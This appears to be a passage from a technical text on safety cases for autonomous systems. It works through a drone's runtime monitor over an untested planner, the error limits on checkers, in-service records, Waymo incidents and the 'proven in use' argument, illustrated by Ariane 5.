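The drone's threshold monitor meets the first condition because it allows every waypoint beyond the threshold and none inside it, so retries cannot get around the monitor. But the company's safety case has another weakness. The monitor's allowed failure rate of once in 10,000 demands depends on the tested planner heading out of bounds at most once in 1,000 hours, and a new planner has no such record.

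The worst possible planner would head for the road on every flight. The drone goes home after a second intervention, so the monitor would face two demands per half-hour flight, or four an hour. To keep escapes to one in 10 million hours, the protection could fail only once in 40 million demands, which is 4,000 times stricter. At one test a minute, demonstrating this would take about 228 years. The company could try to support such a figure with proofs and independent hardware. It would be much easier to give each new planner its own 3,000 trial hours over the closed site, and the tests of the monitor would still count as evidence.

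Wan and colleagues also found a limit that no checker can escape. Sometimes a vehicle's sensors can't reliably distinguish a situation in which a command is safe from one in which it is dangerous. Let α be the chance of wrongly allowing the command, β the chance of wrongly refusing it, and δ a measure of how well the readings separate the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

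Beside the quarry wall, the drone's GPS might give the same reading at 70 metres from the edge as at 30, so δ is 0. A checker that allows one in 10,000 dangerous waypoints must then refuse at least 99.99% of safe ones. If another sensor raised δ to 0.9, the checker would still have to refuse about 10% of safe waypoints. The company's rule against flying beside the wall avoids the problem because the checker never has to classify waypoints there.

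The theorem also covers only the dangers the protection was designed to handle. A new planner might increase other dangers, for example by spending more time near the fence, where pedestrians could climb in.

### What to record in service

The company needs records that show trouble before the drone reaches the road.

| Record | What it can reveal | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each intervention, with the waypoints that led to it | The planner makes mistakes more often than the safety case assumes | Let the planner propose routes only before take-off |
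| Braking strength and distance left after each stop | The trigger threshold is too small | Lower the wind limit until engineers have corrected the threshold |
| Wind, light, GPS quality and load | Staff are flying outside the permitted conditions | Ground the drone and find out why |
| Needless stops | Staff may start to distrust the monitor | Improve the monitor and repeat its tests |
| People seen inside the fence | The fence and gate do not keep people out | Stop flights until the site is secure |
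| Versions of the planner, monitor settings and map | Which tests and proofs apply to the flight | Do not fly an untested combination |

NHTSA asks Waymo for similar details of each incident, including the exact software version, the local time and the GPS coordinates. Zheng and colleagues want developers to keep versions of their specifications too and update them along with the model, its training data and the in-service record.

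Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents. The permission allows a ground speed of up to 25 metres per second, and the monitor's threshold is based on braking of at least 3 metres per second squared. If the braking recorded in a log is only 2.8, the drone would need about 7 metres more to stop from the maximum permitted speed. The company can correct the threshold even if the recorded stop ended well inside the boundary.

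It should also decide in advance how many interventions are too many. If the planner headed out of bounds once in 1,000 hours, a fleet of 20 drones flying 20,000 hours a year in total would average fewer than two interventions a month. At that rate, six or more in a month would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so six is a reasonable threshold for withdrawing the planner's permission to change routes.

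Requests for help can reveal unusual conditions too. In San Francisco's December 2025 power cut, some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the surge in requests from driverless taxis didn't begin until about 5 p.m., according to Waymo. The company could have set a limit on the number of waiting requests and stopped sending cars into the area when that limit was reached.

A company can restrict where and when its vehicles drive without withdrawing them from service. In spring 2026 Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA recorded this as an interim remedy while the company worked on the software. NHTSA also recorded that Waymo stopped using freeways later that year because its cars could enter closed construction zones at speed. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous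 Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. In both cases Waymo knew where the danger was, so it could remove most of it before it had a fix.

### Proven in use

After several years of good service, the company may argue that the planner is "proven in use" and no longer needs the protection. Standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 accept this argument under strict conditions, and DO-178C lets developers offer service history as evidence. The argument has some merit, because real flights include conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

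Service hours count as evidence only if they meet the same conditions as trial hours, the first being that the software has not changed. Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles by July 2025, but an update the following month introduced the school-bus fault.

The way the software is used must also have stayed the same. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket flew with navigation software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well for years. The new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster, and a number became too large for the space the programmers had given it. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

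The company also has to count how often the monitor stops the drone, because counting only boundary crossings would miss the planner's mistakes that the monitor caught. If the monitor stops the drone 30 times and the drone never crosses the boundary, the protection has a good record, but the planner has made 30 mistakes.

With those conditions met, service can justify more trust in the planner. The fleet could fly 30,000 hours in 18 months. If the planner never headed out of bounds in that time, the test-time formula would support an error rate of one in 10,000 hours. That is ten times better than the permission requires, so the requirement on the protection could be ten times less strict. But at that rate, the fleet would still need about 1,500 years of faultless service before the planner's record alone could justify removing the monitor.
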